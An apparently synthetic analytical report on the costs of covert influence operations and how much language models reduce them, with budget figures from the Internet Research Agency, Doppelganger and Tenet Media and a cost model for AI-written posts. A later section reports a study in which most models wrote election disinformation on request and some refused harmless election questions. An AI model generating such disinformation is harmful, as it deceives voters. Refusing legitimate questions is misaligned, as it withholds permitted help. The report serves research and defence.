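# How much language models lower the cost of influence operations

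## What an influence operation has to pay for

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what a target audience believes or does. States run them, and so do private firms that sell the service. Concealment separates them from ordinary advertising and diplomacy. The definition in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers attempts to manipulate opinion or politics by people who hide who they are or what they intend. An embassy that argues its government's case under its own name therefore isn't running an influence operation. Disinformation, the deliberate spread of falsehoods, overlaps with influence operations but isn't the same thing, since a fake local resident who posts only true statements may well be part of one.

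Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a social media post for a fraction of a cent. How much that lowers the cost of an operation depends on what else the operator has to buy.

### One campaign, from order to report

Suppose a ministry wants voters in a neighbouring country to turn against a planned port, and pays a contractor $100,000 for a six-month campaign. (The campaign and all its figures are invented.)

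The contractor's analysts start by reading to find out what people near the port already worry about, then settle on the message that the port will ruin the fishing. Writers turn this into 10,000 short posts. Other staff set up 200 social media accounts and a website that looks like a small local newspaper. Once each account has a persona, an invented identity with its own name, history and manner, the accounts start posting.

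At this point, nobody may have read the message. The ministry wants exposure, which means that members of the target audience see or hear it. To get exposure, the contractor has to buy adverts, join groups that already have members, or get a real journalist to pick up the story. If the message spreads from the contractor's own accounts to real users, news media or officials, that is called breakout. Some of the people who see the message may change their minds about the port. Finally, the contractor reports to the ministry on how well the operation went.

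Real campaigns roughly follow the seven stages described in *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET): reconnaissance, infrastructure, content, deployment, amplification, "trolling" (long arguments with real users), and finally changing people's minds or mobilising them to act. The report compares this process to a digital marketing campaign with malicious intent.

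Influence operations vary a good deal, and so do their costs. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) covers two operations that went well beyond fake social media accounts. The Russian operation had a front organisation with real employees. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real media outlets published to their own readers under the bylines of invented journalists. Both operations also involved internal reporting, which OpenAI's first-hand account, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers in a part on each. In another case, OpenAI (2026) banned accounts, probably from China, whose users had ChatGPT write comments and draw political cartoons, and also edit work reports and help design systems for monitoring social media.

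### The budget lines

The port campaign has five lines in its budget. Content, meaning text, images and video, costs $5,000, or 50 cents for each of the 10,000 posts. Accounts and personas cost $25,000. Distribution, which is everything the contractor does to put the message in front of real people, costs $35,000. Staff and management cost another $25,000, which covers the analysts, the people who run the accounts from day to day, the manager and the reports to the ministry. The last $10,000 replaces what the platforms remove. This line is separate from accounts and personas because it depends on how good the platforms are at finding fakes and hardly at all on what the contractor writes.

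Some of these costs are fixed, so the contractor pays them once, whatever the volume. If the fake newspaper costs $2,000 to build, that comes to $200 an article for ten articles and $2 an article for a thousand. A marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, such as the 50 cents for one more post, and it doesn't shrink as volume grows. A language model cuts the marginal cost of writing but adds a modest fixed cost for setting it up and getting the staff used to it. Accounts are hard to classify as a fixed cost because platforms keep taking them down, so an operator who wants to keep 200 running has to go on paying.

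The one-twentieth share for content was chosen for easy arithmetic, and real operations differ. It isn't absurd, though. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, notes that maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content they post.

### Cost per post, per exposure and per changed mind

Claims about cheap propaganda tend to conflate three costs: writing a post, getting one member of the target audience to see a message, and changing one person's mind. Whoever funds the operation presumably cares about the last.

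Suppose each of the contractor's 10,000 posts reaches 40 real people, for a total of 400,000 exposures. If one exposure in 2,000 changes a mind, the posts change 200 minds. Now suppose a language model cuts the cost of writing by 99% and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing one post | $0.50 | $0.005 | 99% |
| Whole budget | $100,000 | $95,050 | 5% |
| One exposure | $0.25 | $0.24 | 5% |
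| One changed mind | $500 | $475 | 5% |

Writing now costs almost nothing, but this lowers the ministry's total cost by only 5%. A claim that AI has cut the price of propaganda a hundredfold may be right about the cost of writing (the top row), but not about the cost of the whole operation.

The bottom row is also by far the hardest to fill in for a real campaign. Anyone can count posts, and platforms can count views (though a view by another fake account is not an exposure), but nobody can count changed minds this way. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats whether they move public opinion as an open question. If campaigns change almost no minds, the cost of each changed mind is enormous, and cheaper text hardly lowers it.

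### How a saving on content reaches the whole bill

The arithmetic in the table generalises. Call the whole budget B and let s be the content share, the fraction of the budget that goes on producing text, images and video. Content then costs s × B. If its cost falls by a fraction r, the operator saves r × s × B, and so

fall in the whole bill = s × r.

If an operation spends 30% of its budget on content (s = 0.3) and finds a way to produce that content for 70% less (r = 0.7), its total cost falls by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21%. A $100,000 operation that had been spending $30,000 on content would now spend $9,000, for a total of $79,000. The 70% is a reasonable figure to try because it is about the most that Musser estimates a highly reliable model could save on writing short posts when a person still checks each one.

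Because r can't go above 1, the savings on content can't exceed s, content's share of the total cost. If s is 0.3, better language models can cut the total cost by at most 30% through content. The same arithmetic is known in computing as Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a program can save no more than the time that part takes. Once r is around 0.9, further progress in models adds little to these savings, and nearly all the remaining disagreement is about s.

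Savings can exceed this ceiling in two ways. The first is that a model may also save money on other budget lines, each of which adds its share of the budget times the fraction saved on it. Staff and management make up a quarter of the port campaign's budget, so a model that saved a fifth of that work would cut the total by 5%, as much as making the writing almost free. The Chinese users who used a model for their work reports may have been saving money in this way.

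The formula also assumes an operator who wants the same campaign for less money. Many would rather spend the same money and achieve more. For them, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more an operator can achieve with a model than without one. Uplift includes gains in quality, and Musser points out that a pure cost comparison omits the benefit of text with fewer language mistakes and less copying and pasting. Uplift can be larger than s × r, or it can be zero.

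### The binding constraint

Which of these applies depends on the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits the result. Adding more of any other input changes little. An analyst can find the binding constraint by increasing one input, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the result changes.

Try it on the port. At half a cent a post, the contractor's old writing budget of $5,000 now pays for a million posts where it used to pay for 10,000. But there are still only 200 accounts, and each had been putting out 50 posts over the six months. To use up the new supply each would have to put out 5,000, or about 27 a day, mostly to the same few followers as before. Exposures might creep up; they won't rise a hundredfold. Content was not what held this campaign back. Suppose the contractor instead doubles the number of accounts. If the new ones have no followers, little happens. If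 doubling the spending on adverts and outreach takes exposures from 400,000 to 800,000, then distribution was the binding constraint, at least up to that point. (It can move. A contractor who suddenly has a large audience may find that the writers can't keep up.)

Content is one of three serious candidates for an influence operation's main cost. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, argues that many harmful uses of text "bottleneck on human beings to write sufficiently high quality text". This is most plausible where the goal is volume, as when a government floods a discussion to distract people from it and no single post has to convince anyone.

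Distribution is the second candidate for the main cost. In June 2026 OpenAI described a China-linked operation that used AI-made content to play on American worries about energy prices and data centres, and found no evidence that the content had spread meaningfully to a wider audience. Poor distribution could explain that result, but so could bad text, so the case is only weak evidence that distribution is the main cost.

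The remaining candidate for what limits an operation is accounts that pass as real people. An operator with money for adverts can still be short of these, since an advert can't join a neighbourhood group or argue in the replies as a fisherman. The amount spent on accounts doesn't show whether they are the limit. They might be the most expensive item but available in any quantity, in which case they raise the total cost without limiting what the operation achieves. They might also be cheap to open but limit the operation because they are nearly impossible to keep.

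Outsiders can't run the test on a real operation, but the spread of language models comes fairly close to such a test because it made a single input, content, easier to obtain for a great many operators within a few years.

### The dispute around 2020

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the larger versions, in part because it feared they could make disinformation campaigns cheaper. Over the following months, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues watched forums where people organise such campaigns. They found some talk of misusing the model, but little sign that anyone there had the skill or the plans to do it (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). It was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages out of a model without a lot of human oversight.

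The GPT-3 paper describes human writing as a bottleneck, but it also contains much of the sceptical case. The professional threat analysts whom OpenAI consulted had seen no discernible change in operations since GPT-2. They thought language models might not be worth a large investment, since nobody had shown convincingly that they were better than existing ways of producing text. The paper also argues that a bot whose posts make sense 99% of the time saves work, but somebody still has to read everything to catch the other 1%, and that person's time limits how far the operation can grow.

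Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, predicted in *In the Future, Propaganda Will Be Computer-Generated* (2020) that language models would "supercharge" propaganda operations around the world. Ideally, a propagandist would have convincing personas with original things to say, and she thought the models could provide them.

OpenAI and Stanford researchers held a workshop on GPT-3 on 14 October 2020. According to the summary by Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021), *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, some participants thought human labour might remain the more cost-effective way to produce disinformation, while others saw automation as far cheaper than training and paying people. They agreed that someone should study the economics.

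The next major study, CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (May 2021), looked at ability instead, testing GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 excelled at writing varied short messages on a theme with little human help, and it did better still with a skilled operator and editor. The study concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the humans but would let them produce decent messages on a much greater scale. It advised defenders to focus on fake accounts and other infrastructure more than on working out who or what wrote the text. It did not estimate what the editor would cost. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, still treated reliability as the main obstacle. If people have to rewrite much of the output, using a model may cost about as much as hiring writers.

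The sceptics' objection that models were unreliable weakens as models improve, but their objection that labour is cheap hardly depends on the models. If writers cost so little that content is a small part of the budget, then s is small, and even a perfect, free model can't save the operator much. Goldstein and colleagues published a forecast on AI and influence operations in 2023. Musser responded directly to the workshop's call for numbers with a cost model the same year, but it covers only the cost of writing. To find s, we need to look at what operations actually spent.

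## What operations cost before language models

The fullest public accounts of any influence operation come from the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake social media accounts aimed at Russians and foreigners. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Vladimir Putin, funded it through Concord, his catering group. Hackers leaked some of the Agency's papers in 2014, Russian reporters saw others in 2017, and American prosecutors quoted its budgets in 2018. None of these sources divides the money into the five budget lines used for the port campaign, but together they are enough for a rough estimate of the share spent on content.

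### The Internet Research Agency

In June 2014, BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America* described leaked papers in which the Agency had over 600 people and was on course to budget more than $10 million that year, half of it to be paid in cash. The annual total is extrapolated from five months of spending. The man the papers named as leader of the English-language project called them an "unsuccessful provocation", and nobody could prove at the time that they were genuine. Later evidence supports them. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* of February 2018 puts the Agency's monthly budget at over $1.25 million by September 2016 and names Concord as its main funder, as the leaked emails had suggested.

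The cash, half of the $10 million, comes to just under $700 a month for each of 600 people. Spyscape's *Inside Russia's Notorious 'Internet Research Agency' Troll Farm* reports that one employee, Lyudmila Savchuk, got $778 a month in cash. So the cash may well have been the payroll, which is how Musser treats it. If so, wages took about half the money, and because they covered accountants and technicians as well, the share spent on content was probably below 50%. This is a guess about what the cash was for, and the Agency may have paid some people by bank transfer.

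The second American case, against the Agency's chief accountant, shows actual spending. The FBI agent David Holt, in *Criminal Complaint* (2018), quotes the budgets she sent to Concord. The Agency and its sister companies spent about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017 on what they called Project Lakhta. Her budgets itemised even garbage disposal, with separate lines for rent, domain names, adverts, activists and "bloggers", but Holt gives amounts for only a few of them. In the first half of 2018, the project had a proposed budget of over $10 million. It allotted about $60,000 to Facebook adverts, $6,000 to Instagram adverts, and $18,000 to bloggers and the development of Twitter accounts, which together make up less than 1% of the total.

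An unknown part of that $10 million paid for work aimed at Russians. Nextgov's *Russia's Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017) reports figures for the American campaign alone, which were published by the Russian business outlet RBC. Over two years the Agency spent $2.3 million on its US operations. About $120,000 of this (5%) went on promoting its posts on social media. Another $80,000 (3.5%) supported some 100 American activists, who organised 40 rallies without suspecting where the money came from. Most of the total went on staff in Russia, who numbered up to 90 at the peak in 2016.

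Summaries of the RBC report differ on what roughly $1 million a year paid for. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017) gives nearly $1 million as the annual salary bill of the whole Agency, while The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Troll Factory's Methods and Figures Revealed* (2017) gives $1 million as the annual funding of the American department. The second reading is more plausible, because $1 million a year looks far too small a payroll for an organisation of several hundred people. Two years at $1 million, plus the $200,000 for adverts and activists, also comes to $2.2 million, close to RBC's total.

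On these figures, up to 91% of the American campaign's money went on staff. The share spent on content must have been lower, because the staff did more than write. According to the US Department of Justice indictment, employees called specialists created the fake American accounts and posted, working day and night shifts to match US time zones. One specialist's wage could therefore pay for content, accounts and distribution. Other employees studied American political groups, looked after servers, or checked the specialists' posts and told them how to sound more authentic.

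Distribution is the easiest of these costs to miss. The Agency's American pages and groups had more than 6 million subscribers, and $120,000 of promotion is unlikely to have won them all. Staff built up the groups, wrote to activists individually, and asked the administrators of large political groups to publicise rallies. The accounts record this work as salaries, though it would come under distribution in the port campaign's budget. The same is true of the work of replacing what the platforms removed. According to The Moscow Times, a former employee told RBC that whenever Facebook blocked a user, the IT department bought new servers and the work began again. Nobody has estimated the cost of the lost hours.

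Nobody has published records of how the American campaign's staff spent their time, so any estimate of the share of its cost that went to content requires an assumption. If the staff spent between a third and two-thirds of their time producing text and images, content accounted for between 30% and 60% of the cost.

That range may be too high, because the $2.3 million may leave out the Agency's shared costs, such as offices and the finance department. The American desk had up to a third of the Agency's staff, yet its yearly cost was about a tenth of Project Lakhta's 2016 spending. The comparison is rough, since Lakhta also paid for several Russian news sites. Adding $1 million for shared costs would lower the content share to between 20% and 40%. Even 20% is four times the share in the invented port campaign, so cheaper text would have mattered a good deal more to the Agency than to that contractor.

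### What a writer earned and had to produce

In March 2015 the Agency advertised for night-shift "internet operators" who were fluent in English and could write creatively, at $700 to $870 a month. By 2017 writers on the American desk earned about $1,000 and managers about $2,100, according to Nextgov. Musser calculates that the Agency's job adverts from 2014 and 2015 offered $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. The range is wide mainly because the ruble collapsed in late 2014.

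Russian pay could be lower still. In 2022 a reporter from the St Petersburg outlet *Fontanka* applied for a job at Cyber Front Z, a pro-Kremlin commenting operation that seems to have some link to the Agency. It offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour, by Musser's conversion, for 200 comments a shift. That works out at 7 to 11 cents a comment, depending on the length of the shift and the exchange rate. Savchuk's quota at the Agency was 15 posts and 150 to 200 comments a shift. If she worked 20 shifts a month for her $778, each post or comment cost around 20 cents.

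The Agency set different quotas for its English-language project in 2014. Each person was to comment on news articles 50 times a day, tweet 50 times from ten Twitter accounts, and keep six Facebook accounts active. Musser counts only the tweets, which gives five or six posts an hour. A person who met all the quotas would have produced more than 100 items a day, about twice Musser's rate, at about half the cost per item.

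Quotas show how much work managers asked for, not how good it was. BuzzFeed found that most of the comments from the 2014 project were in barely coherent English. According to the project's own reports, American readers reacted very badly to pro-Russian comments and assumed that the commenters were motivated by ideology or money. Ten-cent comments are therefore a poor guide to the price of convincing ones. A Russian speaker is cheap to hire for commenting on Russian sites, but someone who can pass as a Texan costs more and may be impossible to find.

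The project also cost much more than its writers' wages. Its first monthly budget was over $75,000 for 25 employees, or over $3,000 each. That is about three times what a writer on the American desk earned per month in 2017. Startup costs and managers' pay presumably account for some of the difference.

For China, the best-known figure is the "50 cents" that the government supposedly pays its online commenters, the "50 cent army", for each post. The nickname refers to half a yuan, which is worth only about 7 US cents. Musser notes that 50 US cents is close to the 44 cents a post that he calculates from Russian wages, but the match is an accident of translation. A more serious problem is that research Musser cites suggests most of these commenters are salaried bureaucrats who aren't paid by the post. The cost to the government is then whatever other work they would have done in that time,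 which that research doesn't estimate. If they post in slack hours, that cost might be close to zero.

### Doppelganger and the Social Design Agency

Doppelganger, a Russian campaign running since at least 2022, copies the websites of real newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post* and fills the copies with invented articles. Two Moscow companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, built the copies under the direction of the Russian presidential administration, according to the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024). A third organisation, Dialog, ran supposedly independent news brands alongside them. The campaign was experimenting with AI by late 2023, but its methods and plans mostly predate that.

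The FBI agent who swore the affidavit had a large set of the Social Design Agency's internal papers. They list many targets and give prices for a few small items, but the campaign's overall cost can't be worked out from them. The prices are low. Registering one of the campaign's own-brand news sites and putting it online cost between about $17 and $53. At one meeting the planners talked of 40 to 50 websites per country. At the upper price, 50 sites would cost $2,650, excluding design and content.

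Replacing sites was just as cheap. In September 2024 the US government seized 32 of the campaign's domains. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) describes twelve new sites that appeared afterwards, very probably made by the same people. At the same prices, twelve sites cost about $640 at most, so websites were not what limited this operation.

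Writing was also cheap by the agency's own standards. One plan set a target of 1,000 comments a day in each country, or 60,000 a month for France and Germany combined. Five people could write 1,000 comments a day at Cyber Front Z's quota of 200 a shift, and a month's 30,000 comments for one country would cost $2,100 to $3,300 at its wages. Writers who know French or German would cost more, and the agency also paid for translation. The affidavit mentions at least 27 invoices, worth thousands of dollars, for translating articles, some of which ended up on the fake *Washington Post* and Fox News sites. Even if the comments cost five times as much as estimated here, that would be a modest sum for a campaign that a president's senior staff supervised in person.

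The agency also had ways to avoid writing. A manual for its campaign in Ukraine describes a news portal that would carry about 50 items a day. Nine in ten would be reprints from Ukrainian media and commentators who already held useful views, and only one or two would be original. A language model could save very little on such a site, since copying an article was already close to free.

The same manual lists 23 products. Seven are kinds of content, from articles and posts to memes, cartoons and video clips. Six are means of delivery, including adverts, networks of channels on the messaging app Telegram, and a "commenting machine". The other ten are monitoring and analysis, such as a weekly dashboard of topics in the Ukrainian media and a fortnightly digest of Western think-tank reports. The list suggests that a good part of the staff worked on research and on reports for the client, though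 it doesn't show how much was spent on each product, and one may have cost as much as all the rest. The agency was also tracking more than 2,800 people in 81 countries whom it classed as influencers.

Doppelganger lacked readers. Meta called it the largest and most persistent covert Russian operation the company had seen since 2017, but found that some of its fake news brands got little amplification from real users, as CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* reported in December 2023. An analyst at the security firm Recorded Future looked at posts that linked to Doppelganger's articles and saw at most a handful of views on each.

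The agency knew at least part of the reason. It wrote in its plan for the comments that posting links to its own sites in bulk didn't work, because social networks treated them as spam and deleted them. In another plan, it called for "perishable" accounts on the big platforms, which it didn't expect to last. This suggests that accounts and distribution were the main constraint, though dull or implausible articles may also have put readers off.

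### Paying for somebody else's audience

An operator who can't build an audience can pay someone who already has one. The notes from Doppelganger's meetings include the line "we need influencers! A lot of them and everywhere."

The largest known example is Tenet Media, an American company that published videos by well-known right-wing commentators. Michigan Public's *Why Russia's broadcaster RT turned to covertly funding American pro-Trump influencers* (2024) covers the Justice Department's accusation that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, secretly funded the company. According to the indictment, RT spent nearly $10 million. That is almost as much as Project Lakhta, with its hundreds of employees, spent in 2016, and it paid for a few established commentators who already had followers.

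Tenet's spending can't be cleanly divided between content and distribution, because a commentator's fee pays for both a video and an audience that already likes the commentator. A language model could draft the script, but it would have no followers. Most of the fee probably paid for the audience, in which case most of it counts as distribution, and cheaper text would have saved RT very little. Tenet was not an isolated case. *Banned Russian Channel RT Secretly Pays Video Bloggers Who Promote Kremlin Narratives* (Nikolaeva, Korotkova and Velikovsky, 2025) describes RT making secret payments to bloggers whose videos already get millions of views.

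Private firms also sell influence operations to governments and politicians. Publicly known contracts add up to about $60 million in the years to 2020. The true total is surely much higher, since neither side has much reason to disclose them. A contract price also includes the firm's profit and tends to cover several kinds of work, so it is a very poor measure of what the writing cost.

### Why budgets mislead

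Even a genuine budget can overstate what an operation costs, because some of the money may never reach it. In a leaked Kremlin budget for influencing Moldova, up to 30–40% was listed under headings such as "special projects" and "other expenses". Veridica's opinion article *The shadow factory of influence* argues that these lines probably hide embezzlement. It also puts top managers' pay at 250,000 to 400,000 rubles a month and ordinary staff's at 30,000 to 70,000.

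Padding of this kind makes the content share look too small. If content takes 20% of the stated budget and somebody steals 35% of that budget, content is 31% of what the operation actually spends. A contractor whose budget is fixed and whose client can't check the work may also keep the savings from cheaper writing, in which case the state pays the same as before even though the operation costs less to run.

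Contractors also exaggerate what they deliver. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) describes a leak known as "The Factory of Fakes", in which *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and Delfi Estonia received thousands of the Social Design Agency's files. According to Laine and Morozova (2024), the files include a promotional video, made like a film trailer, that advertises "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks".

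Another of the agency's documents, which the US Department of Justice attached to its affidavit, presents Western alarm as proof of success. It lists 15 publications about Doppelganger, from outlets and organisations including Meta, *Le Monde* and *The Washington Post*, as evidence that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". At about the same time, Meta was reporting that few real people were spreading the material. Dividing a budget by a contractor's claimed output gives a cost per post or per reader that is far too low. The same caution applies to a more recently leaked Russian plan for 2026, which sets a target of 50 publications a month on each of four think-tank websites. Khodorkovsky, in *Projects 2026*, warns that the figures are the agency's own and that nobody has verified them.

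Finally, a total may cover far more than the foreign operation that made it newsworthy. Project Lakhta's proposed budget from January 2016 to June 2018 was over $35 million, but the US Department of Justice notes that only part of it was for the United States. RBC's figure of $2.3 million for the American campaign suggests how small that part may have been. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Smoke and mirrors* (2023) reports that Dialog, the third partner in Doppelganger, received 6.5 billion rubles (€67 million) of state money in 2022. Dialog mainly produces propaganda for Russians, so most of that sum was probably not spent on fake American or German news sites.

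In the table below, "measured" figures come from an operator's own records or from reporting on those records, "alleged" figures come from an indictment, and "inferred" figures depend on the assumptions above.

| Operation | Year | Total | Largest line | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, all work | 2014 | Over $10 million (inferred from five months' spending) | Staff, about half (inferred) | Below 50% (inferred) |
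| Project Lakhta, all countries | 2016 | $12 million (measured) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Internet Research Agency, US campaign | Two years, to 2017 | $2.3 million (measured) | Staff, up to 91% (measured) | 20–60% (inferred) |
| Doppelganger | 2022–2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tenet Media | To 2024 | Nearly $10 million (alleged) | Commentators (alleged) | Unknown, probably small |
| For-hire firms, published contracts | To 2020 | About $60 million (measured, incomplete) | Unknown | Unknown |
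| China's "50 cent army" | Any | Unknown | Salaries (inferred) | Unknown |

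## The cost of writing the content

The old budgets gave a rough idea of the content share, s. The saving also depends on r, the fraction by which a language model cuts the cost of content. Musser built a cost model in 2023 to estimate it, and knew of only one earlier public attempt at anything similar, which dealt mainly with faked video and audio. The cost model covers short social media posts of about 40 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies charge by the token.)

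### By hand and with a model

If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts in that hour, each post costs w/L.

With a language model, the writer turns into a reviewer, who prompts the model for drafts, reads each one, perhaps edits it lightly, and either approves it or throws it away. Suppose a person can prompt for and check a post α times faster than write one. This is the review speed-up. The reviewer gets through αL drafts an hour, so each draft costs w/(αL) in wages, plus the inference cost (IC), which is the price of running the model. Only a fraction p of the drafts are good enough to post. This is the usable rate, and it means that the operator needs 1/p drafts on average for every post that goes out. One post therefore costs

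(w/(αL) + IC) / p.

The language model saves money whenever this comes to less than w/L. Inference is usually tiny compared with wages, so leave it out for a moment. Then w/(αLp) has to be less than w/L, and dividing both sides by w/L leaves 1/(αp) < 1, or

α > 1/p.

In other words, the speed-up in checking has to be larger than the number of drafts it takes to get a usable one.

If a writer earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time, each post costs 40 cents. Suppose the same person can check five drafts in the time it takes to write one post (α = 5). Checking 75 drafts an hour costs 8 cents in wages per draft, and inference adds a cent. If half the drafts are usable, each post takes two drafts and costs 18 cents, a saving of 55%. If only one in five is usable, each post takes five drafts and costs 45 cents, so writing by hand is cheaper. The two methods cost the same when 22.5% of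 drafts are usable (p = 0.225). The rule of thumb gives a slightly lower figure, 0.2, because it leaves out the cost of inference.

If we ignore the cost of inference, the saving is 1 − 1/(αp), so it depends only on the product of α and p. This helps because the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a reviewer who fixes weak drafts has a higher p but a lower α than one who only accepts or rejects them.

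### What Musser put in and got out

Musser didn't know the true value of any of these inputs, so he drew each one at random from a range and repeated the calculation 10,000 times.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage (w) | $1.41–$9.53 | Russian job adverts and press reports |
| Posts an hour (L) | 5–25 | Press reports on Russian operations |
| Review speed-up (α) | 2–10 | Studies of programmers |
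| Inference cost per draft | $0.0006–$0.024 | AI companies' prices in June 2023, with a margin |

A post written by hand costs 44 cents on average, with a range of 6 cents to $1.91. When a person reviews the output, a language model starts to save money at an average usable rate of about 0.25, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.51. That 0.25 is roughly the sum of 1/α, which averages 0.20 for α between 2 and 10, and inference at 2023 prices, which adds about 0.04.

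Even a rather unreliable model would have been worth using. Musser estimates that a model producing usable text 75% of the time would save about 67% on each post. Over 10 million posts, that comes to about $3 million, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Judging by the data Twitter released for October 2018 to December 2021, Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey were each linked to accounts that together posted more than 10 million times. Some operations of this size had little writing to save on, though, because many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were automated quotations from the Quran.

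If an operator posts the model's output without human review, the only marginal cost is inference, and the model is always cheaper per post than a writer. Using Musser's averages, each automated post saves about 43 cents, so an operator with a fixed setup cost of $10,000 recovers it after roughly 23,000 posts.

### The weak inputs

The break-even point depends almost entirely on α, and the evidence for α comes from studies of programmers. In one study, programmers accepted 25% of the AI's suggestions and worked about 6% faster, which implies an α of 4.26. Another found that programmers finished a single coding task at least 2.27 times as fast with AI. It didn't report the acceptance rate, but if the rate was close to that in similar studies, α would have been between 9 and 10.5. These estimates roughly span Musser's range of 2 to 10. But checking whether code works has little in common with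 checking whether a post written to pass as a Texan's is convincing.

Musser also cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang, in which college-educated professionals finished tasks in 37% less time with an AI model. The experiment didn't record how often people rejected the model's output, so it can't be used to estimate α. But the saving depends only on the product of α and p, and 37% less time means 37% less in wages, a little over half of Musser's 67%. That figure is probably too low for today, because short posts may well suit a language model better than the professionals' tasks did, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, the experiment suggests that the coding studies made the 2023 estimate look better than it should have.

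The wages come from the few Russian sources described above. The percentage saving depends little on them, because w appears in both the cost of writing and the cost of checking and largely cancels out. The saving in dollars rises with w, so if writers in another country earn twice as much, the $3 million becomes about $6 million.

Musser's intervals reflect only the ranges in the table. They don't account for the possibility that a range may be wrong, or that real operations may not have one reviewer checking one draft at a time.

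### How well models did by 2024

Musser mostly left p open, since it varies with the model and the task. The best evidence on what models could do in the following year comes from *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The team tested 13 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024). They wrote 2,200 malicious prompts, each asking for one piece of an invented British operation: the opening of a news article, a social media profile, a post about the news, or a reply to that post. Half of the prompts concerned false information about how and when to vote, and half concerned false or damaging stories about members of Parliament.

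Most of the models complied, even though the team did not try to get around refusals. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the prompts in any part of the test. The refusals were also poorly targeted. All three models were much more likely to refuse prompts for a right-wing persona than for a left-wing one, and models that refused malicious prompts tended to refuse some harmless questions about elections too. The oldest models seldom refused, but much of what they wrote was incoherent or irrelevant.

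In the second part of the study, 2,340 people in Britain tried to distinguish the models' texts from texts that other researchers had written. Each participant saw 15 items from one model and 15 from people at each of the four stages, and labelled every item as human or AI. For nine of the 13 models, participants labelled the texts as human more than half the time on average. The rate was 62% for Llama 3 and 59% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, both higher than for the human-written texts shown alongside them. The models did worse when the text required local knowledge. On the subject of a changed voting date in London, the average across all the models fell to 44%, and neither Llama 3 nor Gemini 1.0 Pro did better than the human writers. Several small models that run on an ordinary computer did about as well as GPT-4.

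Passing as human is an imperfect measure of whether a text is usable. The test was in one way harder than real use, because the participants knew that some of the texts came from an AI and were looking for them, whereas someone scrolling through replies usually isn't. But it was also easier, because the models had to write only 15 variations on each theme. In the London experiment, the more a model's texts resembled one another, the less often they passed as human, and an operator who wants 10,000 posts about the same port would run into this problem much sooner.

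These scores are out of date. All 13 models are at least two and a half years old, and the newer models in the study did better than the older ones. For short posts in a major language, it is reasonable to assume, though not certain, that the models of late 2026 have a usable rate close to 1. A model that refuses the request has a usable rate of zero.

### $4,500 or 30 cents

Williams and colleagues also compared costs. A Chinese service charged 100 renminbi, about $15, for an article of 500 to 800 words. At ten articles a day, an operator would pay about $4,500 a month. Generating the same number of articles would cost 30 cents with Gemini, or $9 with Llama 3 on a rented machine. Taken at face value, either model cuts the cost by more than 99%.

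The $15 is a price that includes the seller's profit and overheads, while the 30 cents is only the cost of generating the text. The $15 also comes from a 2017 report on the Chinese market, seven years older than the models. The 30 cents doesn't include having anyone read the text. It also excludes everything that happens to an article after it is written, but the study compares only the writing stage.

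The study's figure for Gemini leaves out the cost of a person to check the articles. If someone on Musser's middle wage of $5.47 an hour spends ten minutes checking each of the 300 articles, the work takes 50 hours and costs about $274. The monthly bill is still 94% lower than $4,500, but it is about 900 times the study's figure, and almost all of it is wages.

### Late-2026 prices

In June 2023, the most powerful version of GPT-4 that Musser considered cost $60 per million tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI began selling its cheap GPT-6 Luna at 50 cents per million output tokens and 10 cents per million input tokens (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). That is a 120-fold fall in the price of output, for a far better model. Meta charges the same for its low-cost model (EconoTimes, *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens*, 2026). OpenAI's mid-range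 GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. When OpenAI replaced it with the better GPT-6.2 Sol in November, it kept those prices, according to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

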